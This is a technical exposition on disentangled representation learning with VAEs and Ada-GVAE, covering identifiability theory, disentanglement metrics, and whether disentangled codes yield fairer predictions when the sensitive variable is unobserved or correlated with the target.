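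As with the earlier sum-and-difference mixture, a predictor limited to one threshold performs differently on the two codes. Using z₁, it is fair and always right. On the rotated code, the rule "u₂ is positive" is right for only 75% of people, and it gives a positive answer to 75% of the group with s = 1 but 25% of the other group.

The theorem also applies to non-Gaussian factors. For example, given two independent uniform factors, we can convert each value to the matching Gaussian quantile, rotate the pair, and convert back. The two new values are also uniform and independent, but each depends on both original factors.

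It does assume that any generating process is possible. Locatello and colleagues point out that real processes may have structure that a method could exploit. To exploit it, the method needs a built-in preference for certain codes that matches the data.

### Why VAEs sometimes succeed

The VAE objective does depend on how the code is rotated, because the clouds are usually not round. In a standard VAE, a cloud can be wider along one axis than another, but it cannot lie at an angle to the axes. Suppose the ideal cloud has variance 0.01 for one factor and 0.25 for the other. Rotating the code by 45 degrees would make the ideal cloud diagonal, and the best axis-aligned replacement would score about 0.96 nats per observation lower on the VAE objective than the unrotated code.

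Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested whether this restriction matters by replacing the axis-aligned cloud of a β-VAE with a flexible one and leaving the rest of the objective unchanged. DCI disentanglement is a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when each dimension of the code helps to predict only one factor. Over ten training runs, the average DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered coloured objects. If independence were the main cause of disentanglement, the flexible version should have scored higher, because it can match the independent prior more closely.

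The preference helps only when the factors change the observation in sufficiently different ways and the encoder is more certain about some factors than others. A developer without labels cannot assume this holds for insurance records or photographs of people.

### Ada-GVAE: learning from pairs

Pairs of observations can supply the missing information. If two images differ in one factor, a disentangled code should differ in one dimension, whereas a rotated code would differ in two. Ada-GVAE, which Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, introduced, exploits this without being told which factors changed or how many. For each pair (x₁, x₂), training goes as follows:

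1. The encoder turns both observations into clouds, with a mean and a variance for each dimension.
2. For each dimension i, the algorithm computes the divergence δᵢ = KL(q(zᵢ | x₁) ‖ q(zᵢ | x₂)).
3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence, τ = ½ (max δᵢ + min δᵢ).
4. It treats every dimension with δᵢ below τ as shared, and replaces both means with their average and both variances with theirs.
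5. The decoder reconstructs both observations from the modified codes. The training objective is the β-VAE objective, summed over the pair.

For instance, with four dimensions and a variance of 0.04 throughout, the divergence is the squared difference between the means divided by 0.08:

| Dimension | Mean for x₁ | Mean for x₂ | Divergence | Means after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.125 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
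| 2 | −0.50 | −0.46 | 0.02 | −0.48 and −0.48 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 18 | 0.30 and 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.90 |

The threshold is 9.01, so only the third dimension can still differ. The decoder must use that dimension to reproduce every difference between the two images.

Now suppose the code is rotated by 20 degrees, so that a change of 1.2 in one factor moves one dimension by 1.13 and another by 0.41. The divergences in these dimensions are about 15.9 and 2.1. The algorithm averages the second dimension, which erases part of the real difference and makes both reconstructions worse. Training can lower this error by rotating the code back towards the true axes.

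The threshold is a rule of thumb, though. At rotations between about 35 and 55 degrees, both dimensions exceed it and the algorithm averages neither, so this correction disappears. If we knew that exactly one factor had changed, the algorithm could solve this problem by keeping only the dimension with the largest divergence.

### What the theorem assumes

Locatello and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs and obeys the assumptions must recover the true factors, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. They assume the following:

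- The factors are continuous and independent, and each changed factor takes a fresh value from its usual distribution.
- The generating function is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse. Each observation therefore determines all its factors, including any noise.
- Every pair differs in the same number k of factors, and k is known.
- For every factor, there is some chance that two randomly drawn sets of shared factors have that factor, and nothing else, in common.

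Taken literally, the last condition excludes many pairs that are almost identical. If only one of seven factors changes in each pair, any two shared sets have at least five factors in common. This gap seems harmless, because an earlier step of the proof separates the changed factors from the shared ones, which already isolates a factor that changes alone.

The practical algorithm departs from these assumptions, as it estimates k for each pair and learns from finite data.

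### The comparison with unsupervised models

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 weakly supervised models and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones on five data sets. The unsupervised group consisted of β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE and AnnealedVAE, which gradually relaxes the limit on information. The weakly supervised group included Ada-GVAE, a close variant with a different averaging rule, and two older methods that receive information about which factors changed. The medians for DCI disentanglement, with a random number of changed factors in each pair, were:

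| Data set | Best unsupervised method | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4% (β-TCVAE) | 47.9% |
| SmallNORB (toy figures) | 32.7% (FactorVAE) | 33.8% |
| Cars3D (car models) | 27.8% (β-TCVAE) | 54.0% |
| Shapes3D (the 3DShapes data) | 70.9% (β-TCVAE) | 94.6% |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 28.7% (FactorVAE) | 40.1% |

Ada-GVAE performed best on every data set, but its lead on SmallNORB was only about one point, and some unsupervised methods did better there on other metrics. It was still far from fully separating the factors on the only data set with photographs of a real robot. It worked best when a single factor changed per pair, and usually with β = 1, so it did not need the heavier penalty that makes β-VAE lose detail. Its codes also supported fairer predictions in the paper's tests.

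Two older methods, GVAE and ML-VAE, did worse when several factors differed within a pair but only one was labelled as different, because they forced the others to be equal. This matters for anyone who labels pairs of people as "same except for sex".

### Where pairs of people could come from

In these experiments, the researchers created pairs by choosing factor values and selecting the matching images. But nobody can photograph a person twice with only their sex or ethnic origin changed. Locatello and colleagues leave data with unobserved factors to future work, but the assumptions of their theorem provide a way to judge substitutes for such pairs.

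Pairs of photographs of the same person are easy to find. The two photographs differ in lighting, pose and expression, but sex, ethnic origin, bone structure and usually skin tone stay the same. Such pairs can separate the block of changing factors from the block of permanent ones, but they cannot separate sex from bone structure, because no pair shares one without the other. A phone that estimates the lighting of a room needs only the changing factors, so photographs of the same people in different rooms could in principle solve the earlier problem with skin tone. But if the target y is a lasting characteristic, such as the risk of a disease, it would be in the same block as the sensitive variable s, and the pairs could not separate the two.

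A brother and sister differ in sex but share parents and much of their upbringing. However, they also differ in many genes, and often in age, first name and occupation, and these differences are not independent of each other. Full siblings rarely differ in ethnic origin, so they give little help with that variable.

A developer could look for other people with similar records but a different sex. This requires knowing each person's sex, s, so it is impossible if nobody recorded it. Even with s, the developer can match people only on recorded characteristics.

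Another option is to create the pairs by artificial editing. An image generator could change the apparent sex of a face, but it might also add make-up or longer hair if these were correlated with sex in its training data. These changes would then occur together in pair after pair, and nothing in the training would push Ada-GVAE to encode them in separate dimensions. For text, a program can change only the first name and pronouns in a job application, but this leaves subtler signs of sex, such as a career break.

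For the car insurer, it is unclear what an ideal pair of records would look like. If ethnic origin changes while district, occupation and income stay fixed, the two records may differ only in the first name, or not at all. If the other characteristics change too, the records no longer share most factors.

### Assumptions that now suffice without labels

Theorists are still looking for conditions under which the observations alone, or observations from several settings, determine the factors, a property called identifiability. *DSReg* (2026), which presents a method from this line of work, notes that earlier guarantees always depend on structure from outside the learning objective. The newer results differ in the structure they require, and so in how well they suit data about people.

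Simon and colleagues require neither independent factors nor pairs. Apart from technical conditions, they assume that small changes in different factors alter the observation in perpendicular directions, and that every combination of factor values is possible. For images, the first assumption means that multiplying the changes caused by two different factors pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero. In tests with 720 models on synthetic data, training with this constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, even when they were strongly dependent, while models trained without it consistently failed.

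Opening the mouth and changing hair colour affect different pixels, so they would satisfy the first assumption. Skin tone and lighting would violate it because lighter skin and a brighter lamp both brighten the pixels of the face, so the products are positive and cannot cancel out. The theorem therefore does not cover the example in which an unrecorded skin tone biased a prediction.

The second assumption is weaker than independence. For example, hair length and gender are correlated, but people of any gender can have long or short hair. Kumar and colleagues mention a rarer combination, women with beards in CelebA, and doubt that the task is even well defined for natural dependencies of this kind. Rare combinations still satisfy the assumption, but a finite dataset may contain no examples of them.

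Other results rely on the pattern of which factors influence which recorded variables. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) describes earlier work that assumes this pattern is sparse and therefore does not need the factors to be independent. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) weakens the requirement on the pattern. Given further technical conditions, the factors are identifiable if no two of them influence exactly the same set of recorded variables.

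In the insurer's data, suppose that ethnic origin influences first name and district, income influences district, occupation and car, and sex influences first name, occupation and car. Each factor then has its own region. But religion may also influence first name and district, which puts it in the same region as ethnic origin, and age may influence first name, occupation and car, which puts it in the same region as sex. To tell these factors apart, the insurer would need more variables and would have to be right about which factors influence them.

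Separating blocks of factors is a more modest aim, and it could be enough for fairness if y and s fell into different blocks. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proves that blocks are identifiable under minimal assumptions about the factors' distribution, even for some non-invertible generating processes. But the blocks must still act on the observation through independent mechanisms, so shared effects like those of skin and light remain a problem.

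Most of these theorems concern continuous factors. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) treats categorical factors, which suits recorded sex better, but it also requires a sparse pattern of influences.

Data from several places or periods offer another way to learn a disentangled code. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises a result for linear models that one perfect intervention per factor is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary for disentanglement. A perfect intervention sets a factor independently of its usual causes, which is impossible for a person's ethnic origin.

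Natural differences between settings can replace interventions if other assumptions hold. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes a theorem for linear Gaussian models that requires rich variation between settings and a reference setting in which the factors do not influence each other. For the insurer, that would be a place where ethnic origin has no effect on income or occupation. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) assumes less about how the factors produce the data, but the recovered version of a factor may still contain some of its direct causes. If ethnic origin affects income, the dimension for income could therefore still carry information about ethnic origin.

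## Choosing among trained codes when the sensitive variable is hidden

A developer usually cannot check the assumptions behind these theorems, and so cannot use them to confirm that a particular encoder has separated the factors. In practice, the developer trains many encoders with different penalties and random starting weights, and has to choose one. Disentanglement can guide this choice only if more disentangled codes lead to fairer predictions and the developer can recognise such codes without labels for s. Most of the evidence on whether these two conditions hold comes from the 2019 fairness study by Locatello and colleagues.

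### The design of the 2019 study

The researchers reused 12,600 encoders from Locatello and colleagues' comparison of unsupervised methods. The encoders had been trained on seven data sets with the six methods named earlier, using six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per strength. Every encoder had the same architecture and produced a code of ten numbers.

The seven data sets contain images of shapes and objects, not people. Four are versions of dSprites: the original white shapes, shapes in random colours, shapes on a noisy background, and shapes on patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. Cars3D and Shapes3D contain rendered objects. SmallNORB, the only set of photographs, shows toy figures at chosen angles under chosen lighting. In all seven sets, the factors are independent and the researchers know their exact values.

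The experiment had three stages:

1. An encoder learned a code from the images alone.
2. The researchers chose one factor as y and trained gradient-boosted trees to predict it from the codes of 10,000 labelled images. This method builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.
3. They chose another factor as s and measured how much the predictions varied with it.

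They did this for every pair of factors, for example with an object's shape as y and the colour of the wall behind it as s. They then averaged over the pairs to give each code a single unfairness score. In total, they evaluated more than 90,000 predictors.

### The unfairness score

The score compares the overall distribution of predictions with the distribution for each value of s:

unfairness(ŷ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s))

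Here |S| is the number of values s can take. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Suppose a predictor classifies shapes, and half of the images are red and half are blue:

| Predicted shape | Red images | Blue images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Square | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Oval | 20% | 40% | 30% |

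For red images, the differences from the last column are 10, 0 and 10 points, so the total variation is 10 points. The total variation is also 10 points for blue images, so the unfairness score is 10%.

For yes-or-no predictions and two equally common groups, the score is half the demographic parity gap. The threshold predictor in the earlier lending example has a gap of 50 points, so it would score 25%.

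A predictor can score zero without being useful. One that gives every image the same answer scores zero. One that is always right also scores zero, because y and s are independent in these data. Predictors between these extremes can be unfair.

### The main findings

The unfairness score reached 15% to 25% on five of the seven data sets, even though y and s were independent. Each figure is an average over all pairs of factors for one code, so some pairs must have scored at least as high. Scores also varied widely between codes for the same data set, and some were low.

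Locatello and colleagues then used rank correlation to measure how closely the order of the codes by unfairness matched their order by each of six disentanglement scores. Unfairness tended to fall as disentanglement rose on all seven data sets, for every score except Modularity. The relationship was strongest for DCI Disentanglement, followed by the Mutual Information Gap (MIG). A rank correlation does not show how much unfairness a developer would avoid by choosing a more disentangled code.

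### How the disentanglement scores work

The calculation of DCI Disentanglement, the score used earlier to compare Ada-GVAE with unsupervised methods, has four steps:

1. Train boosted trees to predict each factor from the code, and record how important each dimension is for each factor.
2. For each dimension, divide its importances by their sum, so that they form a probability distribution over the factors.
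3. Subtract the entropy of this distribution from 1, with the entropy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The result is 1 if the dimension helps with a single factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them.
4. Average over the dimensions, weighting each by its share of the total importance.

MIG is instead calculated factor by factor. For each factor, we find the two dimensions that carry the most information about it, subtract the lower mutual information from the higher, and divide by the factor's entropy. The score is the average of these values over all factors. It is high when one dimension carries much more information about a factor than any other dimension does.

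Modularity, like DCI Disentanglement, is meant to measure whether each dimension depends on only one factor. With N factors, let θ be a dimension's mutual information with its main factor. The dimension scores

1 − (sum of its squared mutual information with the other factors) / (θ² · (N − 1))

and the final score is the plain average over dimensions.

To compare the three formulas, we apply them to the same mutual information, although DCI Disentanglement normally uses the importances from the trees. Let y and s be independent, each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5. The sum y + s carries 0.5 bits of information about each of them. The third code below contains this sum and nine other dimensions, each with 0.01 bits about y and none about s. The last column is for the best predictor that uses a single threshold.

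| Code | MIG | DCI Disentanglement | Modularity | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (y, s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| (y + s, y − s) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| y + s and nine nearly empty dimensions | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 25% |

The third code gets a high Modularity score because each of its nine nearly empty dimensions counts as much as the one that holds almost all the information. DCI Disentanglement gives those nine little weight. Modularity also penalizes partial mixing less, because it squares the mutual information. A dimension with 0.6 bits of mutual information with y and 0.3 bits with s scores 0.75 on Modularity but only 0.08 on the DCI formula.

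Locatello and colleagues do not explain why Modularity fails to track fairness, but these properties are a likely reason. Their later results fit this explanation. In the 2020 study that introduced Ada-GVAE, they report median scores for eight methods. On SmallNORB, AnnealedVAE had the highest Modularity, at 98.5%, and the lowest result on each of the other five scores. The same was true on MPI3D, the photographs of a robot arm.

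MIG has a different weakness. It does not penalise a dimension for holding two factors, so the third code gets 0.50 even though its main dimension mixes y and s completely. Locatello notes in his thesis that the argument for fairness relies on the property that DCI Disentanglement measures. He also shows two Shapes3D models that look about equally disentangled, but the two scores rank them in opposite orders. One model has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI Disentanglement of 0.77, and the other has 0.33 and 0.94.

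DCI Disentanglement may have done well partly because it and the unfairness score both use boosted trees. The DCI score is low when the trees rely on the same dimensions to predict y and s, and the unfairness score measures what happens when boosted trees predict y from those dimensions. This can't be the whole explanation, since MIG uses no trees and came second.

### Adjusting for accuracy

More disentangled codes also tended to give more accurate predictions in the study, and accuracy alone limits the unfairness score, as it does the demographic parity gap, when y and s are independent. Let e be a predictor's overall error rate and eₛ its error rate for one value of s. The distribution of its predictions for that value can differ from the true distribution of y by at most eₛ, and its overall distribution by at most e. Therefore

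TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s)) ≤ e + eₛ

If all values of s are equally common, averaging over them gives an unfairness score of at most 2e, where e is the predictor's error rate. For example, a predictor that is wrong 3% of the time has an unfairness score of at most 6%, however entangled its code is.

Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether disentanglement is still related to fairness among codes of similar accuracy. For each code, they found the five others with the closest average accuracy and subtracted these neighbours' mean scores from the code's own. Suppose a code has a DCI Disentanglement of 0.40 and an unfairness of 6%, and its neighbours average 0.30 and 8%. Its adjusted values are +0.10 and −2 percentage points, so it is more disentangled and fairer than the average of codes with similar accuracy.

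The correlation became weaker after this adjustment but mostly remained. Modularity was again uncorrelated with fairness. The correlation also disappeared for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and for DCI Disentanglement, MIG and the SAP score on SmallNORB. These last three include the two scores most closely related to fairness overall, and SmallNORB is the only data set made of photographs. One data set is too few to show that photographs are the reason, but the result suggests that the relationship may not hold on realistic data.

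The adjustment matches codes by their average accuracy over all factors, so two matched codes can still differ in how well they predict a particular y. It may also remove part of a real effect. If disentangling a code makes predictions fairer by making them more accurate, comparing only equally accurate codes hides that benefit.

### What the correlation cannot show about cause

Locatello and colleagues warn that their correlations depend on which models they included, and that other methods or settings might give a different relationship. Their study did not vary disentanglement while holding everything else fixed. The codes differed in method, penalty and random seed, each of which can affect disentanglement and fairness separately. For example, a heavy penalty may make an encoder discard most of its information about y, so the trees have to rely on weak evidence that also varies with s.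 The dimensions may look entangled as well, but rearranging them would not make the predictions fair.

A more direct test would rotate a trained code so that its factors mix, then train the same kind of predictor on the original and rotated versions. Both versions hold the same information, so any difference in unfairness would come from how that information is arranged. The study does not include this test, and it measured fairness only with boosted trees, whereas a rotation-invariant neural network would perform equally well on both versions.

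The 2019 paper concludes that disentangled codes "allow to train fairer classifiers, regardless of their accuracy". Locatello's thesis says only that they might help, which fits the evidence better.

### Why the usual ways of choosing a model fail

Even if disentanglement makes predictions fairer, a developer without labels for the factors can't calculate DCI Disentanglement or MIG. Nor is it enough to choose a method that did well elsewhere. In Locatello and colleagues' comparison of unsupervised methods, the choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so two encoders trained with identical settings can differ greatly in how disentangled they are.

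The researchers also tested whether good settings transfer between data sets. They picked the setting with the best result on one score and one data set, then compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen model. With the same score and a new random seed, the picked setting did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials on the same data set, but in only 59.3% of trials on a randomly chosen data set. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the estimated total correlation, had no consistent relationship with disentanglement.

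A few labels can help a developer who has s during training. Locatello reports that MIG or DCI Disentanglement, calculated from 100 labelled images, could identify well-disentangled models on four data sets, even when the labels were coarse or each had a 10% chance of being random. With labels for only two of the factors, the ranking of models was less reliable but still useful. The experiment did not measure fairness, which would be difficult to estimate directly from so few labels because, with 50 people in each group and positive rates near 50%, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is about 10 percentage points.

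### Choosing the most accurate predictor

Accuracy is easier to measure than fairness, because the developer already has y to train the predictor. Locatello and colleagues tested accuracy as a substitute for fairness by repeatedly drawing a data set, a random seed, a target and a sensitive factor. Each time, they trained a predictor on each of the 36 codes with that data set and seed, then compared the most accurate predictor with a randomly chosen one. The most accurate predictor was fairer 84.2% of the time. If accuracy and fairness were unrelated, this would happen about 50% of the time.

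On average, the rule chose a predictor that was fairer than roughly 30 of the 36 candidates. This doesn't show how much fairer the predictor was, or whether it was fair enough to use. The result is also only weak evidence for disentanglement, because the limit of twice the error rate would favour accurate predictors even if no code were disentangled.

The rule fails when the best evidence about y depends on s. In the earlier example with loan records and a questionnaire, choosing by accuracy would select the unfair predictor that uses both sources over the fair one that uses only the questionnaire. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is not guaranteed to work, because disentanglement is probably not the only thing that affects both accuracy and fairness.

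This rule needs the target y but not the sensitive variable s, because accuracy compares ŷ with y. A developer who publishes a general-purpose code before anyone has chosen a target therefore can't use it. In one passage of the 2020 study, Locatello and colleagues write that the rule requires the sensitive variable, but their summary of the same experiment implies that it requires the target. Locatello corrects the passage in his thesis.

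### Choosing by Ada-GVAE's reconstruction loss

Ada-GVAE provides a selection criterion that requires neither y nor s, only pairs of observations that share most of their factors. The criterion is the reconstruction error for both observations after the averaging step. This error tends to be higher when a code mixes the factors.

Across Ada-GVAE models, this loss correlated with unfairness as strongly as the disentanglement scores did. When each training pair differed in one factor, the models with the lowest loss led to fairer predictions than the unsupervised models chosen by accuracy.

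This comparison changes several things at once. Unlike the unsupervised models, the Ada-GVAE models learned from pairs, so the improvement may come from better training rather than a better way of choosing. The result also comes from the most favourable kind of pair, which nobody can collect for a person's sex or ethnic origin. The study reports no percentage comparable to the 84.2%.

Choosing models by their loss usually led to β = 1, the lightest penalty in the experiment. A lighter penalty allows better reconstruction in any VAE, so part of the correlation may reflect the choice of β. The pooled correlation does not show whether a developer who has already settled on β = 1 can use the loss to distinguish good random seeds from bad ones.

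### Comparing trained codes with each other

Another criterion requires no labels and no pairs. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, start from the idea that disentangled codes resemble each other, while each entangled code mixes the factors in its own way. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), works as follows:

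1. Train several encoders with the same settings but different random seeds.
2. For each pair of encoders, measure how closely every dimension of one code matches every dimension of the other, ignoring order and sign.
3. Give the pair a high score if each informative dimension has one strong match and no others.
4. Take the median of an encoder's scores over all its pairs.

Suppose two encoders each produce a code with two informative dimensions. If the dimensions match perfectly one to one, the pair scores 1. If one code is a 45-degree rotation of the other, each dimension correlates at about 0.71 with both dimensions of the other code, and the score falls to 0.35.

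Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models and found that it performed about as well as scores that use factor labels. On the fairness task from the 2019 study, it did better than the published results for those scores. UDR therefore best suits a developer who has no record of s and no pairs.

However, encoders can agree without having separated the factors. If two characteristics nearly always occur together, every encoder may put them in the same dimension, and the encoders would still score well on UDR because they mix the two consistently. UDR is also designed not to penalize an encoder for learning only some of the factors, so a high-ranking code may lack the information needed to predict y.

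### Later tests and realistic data

Few later studies have tested the claim about fairness, and there seems to be no replication on photographs or records of people that kept s hidden throughout training. Wan and colleagues' 2021 survey says disentanglement has been "demonstrated" to be effective without s, but cites the 2019 study as support. The survey's example is a code for faces that separates skin colour from hair length, although the 2019 study used no faces.

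Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, extended the evaluation to codes derived from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images from random codes. They searched those random codes for directions that each change one visible property, then trained an encoder to recover positions along these directions from an image. The encoder's codes performed about as well as the best existing ones on disentanglement scores and fairness, but the tests again used standard benchmarks such as Shapes3D and MPI3D.

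*Group-disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization* (2021) reports that its weakly supervised model made fairer and more accurate predictions than a method trained on labels for the sensitive variable s. The model's training reserves one part of the code for chosen sensitive factors, such as gender or age, so the results do not show how well it works when nobody has identified the sensitive factor.

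Researchers could run a more realistic test with existing data by training encoders and predictors on CelebA without its labels for sex, and using those labels only to measure unfairness. But many characteristics one might predict from these photographs, such as whether someone has a beard, are correlated with sex. The 2019 study excluded such correlations by design.

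## What happens when the sensitive and target variables are correlated

The argument for disentangling assumes that y and s are independent, but they rarely are in data about people. If illness, high income or insurance claims are more common in one group than in another, y is harder for the encoder to separate from s. Even if the encoder separates them, predictions still differ between groups.

For example, let c₁ and c₂ be two Gaussian factors with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Let y = 1 when c₁ is positive and s = 1 when c₂ is positive. Then y = 1 for about 80% of the group with s = 1 and about 20% of the other group, so a perfect predictor of y has a demographic parity gap of 59 points. If the code is entangled and the predictor relies on the sum c₁ + c₂, it predicts y = 1 for 90% of one group and 10% of the other, a gap of 80 points. Disentangling the code could remove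 the extra 20 points or so, but not the other 59.

### Why the best-fitting model is entangled

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use foot length and body height to explain the first problem. These are different characteristics, but tall people tend to have long feet. A VAE's prior treats the dimensions of the code as independent. If each characteristic had its own dimension, the model would generate short people with long feet far more often than they occur, so it would fit the data worse than a model whose dimensions mix the two.

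Their Proposition 1 states this formally. It assumes that the model's prior factorises, that the true distribution of the factors does not, and that some smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse turns the factors into variables distributed like the prior. A model can then fit the data as well as possible only if its code is entangled. The proof has four steps:

1. The model's shortfall in average log-likelihood is KL(p*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)), where p* is the true distribution and p_θ is the model's. It is zero only if the two are the same.
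2. Träuble and colleagues assume that the model has the correct process from factors to observations. The shortfall then becomes KL(p*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)), where p_θ(c) is the distribution of factors that the model implies.
3. In a disentangled model, each factor is a function of a single dimension. The dimensions are independent, so p_θ(c) factorises. Since p*(c) does not, the shortfall is greater than zero.
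4. An entangled model can use the function that turns the factors into the prior, which makes the shortfall zero.

For the Gaussian factors above, (c₁ + c₂)/√3.6 and (c₁ − c₂)/√0.4 are independent and each has variance 1. A code with these two variables as its dimensions matches the prior exactly, but each dimension mixes both factors.

Entangled and disentangled codes can fit independent factors equally well, by the impossibility theorem. When the factors are correlated, the entangled code fits better, by an amount that depends on the correlation. If each observation determines its factors, the smallest possible shortfall in a disentangled model's fit is the total correlation of the true factors. For two Gaussian factors, this is 0.51 nats per observation at a correlation of 0.8 but only 0.09 at 0.4. A VAE's axis-aligned posteriors can favour separate factors, and this may outweigh the entangled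 code's advantage when the correlation is weak.

### How much entanglement correlation causes in practice

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to measure the effect. They created correlations in dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D by sampling some combinations of two factors more often than others, with probabilities

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

Here α puts the two factors on the same scale, and σ is the spread around the line that links them, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The unsupervised part of the study covered 2,880 models, trained with the same six methods as the 2019 fairness study.

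To score the entanglement of a pair of factors, the researchers trained boosted trees to predict every factor from the code, then linked each factor to the dimensions that the trees relied on. They removed the links in order of importance, starting with the weakest. A pair gets a high score if its two factors stay connected through shared dimensions until only strong links remain. The average scores were:

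| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs at σ = 0.2 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two data sets. Two other Shapes3D pairs, object colour with size and object colour with viewing angle, scored 0.29 and 0.25 at the strongest correlation. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one dimension typically captured variation along the main line of the correlation and another captured variation across it, like the sum and difference in the Gaussian example.

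Averaged over all factors, the usual disentanglement scores showed no clear trend as the correlation grew, so they did not reveal that the correlated factors were entangled. When the researchers scored only the correlated pair, DCI Disentanglement detected the entanglement, while the other scores showed a weak trend or none. A developer who chooses a representation by its overall score could therefore miss entanglement between the two factors that matter most for fairness.

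Unfairness between the correlated factors also rose as the correlation strengthened. The study's main text describes the unfairness measure as a variant of demographic parity based on mutual information between the code and the factors, while the appendix describes it as demographic parity for the correlated pair. Some models trained on image pairs later reached an unfairness of zero. An informative predictor normally cannot reach zero on data where y and s are correlated, so the measure probably reflects entanglement rather than the gap that remains with a perfect code.

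### Repairing the code with labels or pairs

A few labels can undo much of the entanglement after training. Träuble and colleagues used boosted trees to find the two dimensions that mattered most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from these dimensions to the two factors, and replaced the dimensions with the regression's estimates. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score on Shapes3D fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labelled images, the score at the strongest correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.15.

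This repair requires labels for both factors, so a developer can use it only if someone recorded s for training. Linear regression also fails when the entanglement involves more than two dimensions, or when a factor has no natural order, as with colour and most records of ethnic origin. A small neural network with 1,000 labels partly solved the problem, reducing the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. The labelled images for this test came from a sample in which the factors were independent.

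Träuble and colleagues trained 360 Ada-GVAE models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. They kept the correlation intact, so a change in one of the correlated factors was usually small. Many of the models still separated the factors perfectly, and their unfairness was much lower than that of the unsupervised models. A further 1,020 models gave similar results when some pairs broke the correlation. However, pairs that differ only in a person's sex or race may be impossible to create.

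### Training without the assumption of independence

Another approach is to stop penalising correlation. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) requires only that every combination of factor values be possible, however rare. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. Simon and colleagues' later identifiability theorem for dependent factors makes the same assumption.

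Their penalty, HFS, compares the codes in a batch with the combinations that could occur:

1. For two dimensions of the code, list every combination of a value from the first with a value from the second.
2. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest actual code in the batch.
3. Take the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat this for every pair of dimensions and add up the results.

Suppose the codes in a batch are (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). The combination (0, 1) is missing, and the nearest code is 0.71 away. Adding one observation at (0, 1) and one at (1, 0) would reduce the largest such distance to 0.5. Total correlation would hardly change if these combinations were rare, because it depends on how often each combination occurs. HFS can also detect some rotations. If the true factors fill a square, a code rotated by 45 degrees fills a diamond, which leaves the corners of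 the surrounding square empty.

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models. These are the median DCI Disentanglement scores on Shapes3D, measured on test images without correlations:

| Correlations in the training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with HFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 91.2% |
| One pair of factors | 71.6% | 80.9% |
| Two pairs | 55.6% | 67.6% |
| Three pairs | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| One factor correlated with all others | 38.0% | 63.5% |

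HFS helped in every case, but strong correlations still lowered its scores considerably. On MPI3D, HFS scored 32.8% without correlations and 14.3% with three correlated pairs. The HFS penalty needs no labels, and lower penalties on the training data went with better disentanglement on the test data. The penalty may therefore also help a developer choose among codes when s is unobserved.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a smaller drop in disentanglement. Its method requires that recombined parts of different codes produce valid images, so it does not penalise correlated factors. On Shapes3D, its DCI score fell from 0.84 without correlations to about 0.80 with one to three correlated pairs of factors. The test used three random seeds and did not measure fairness.

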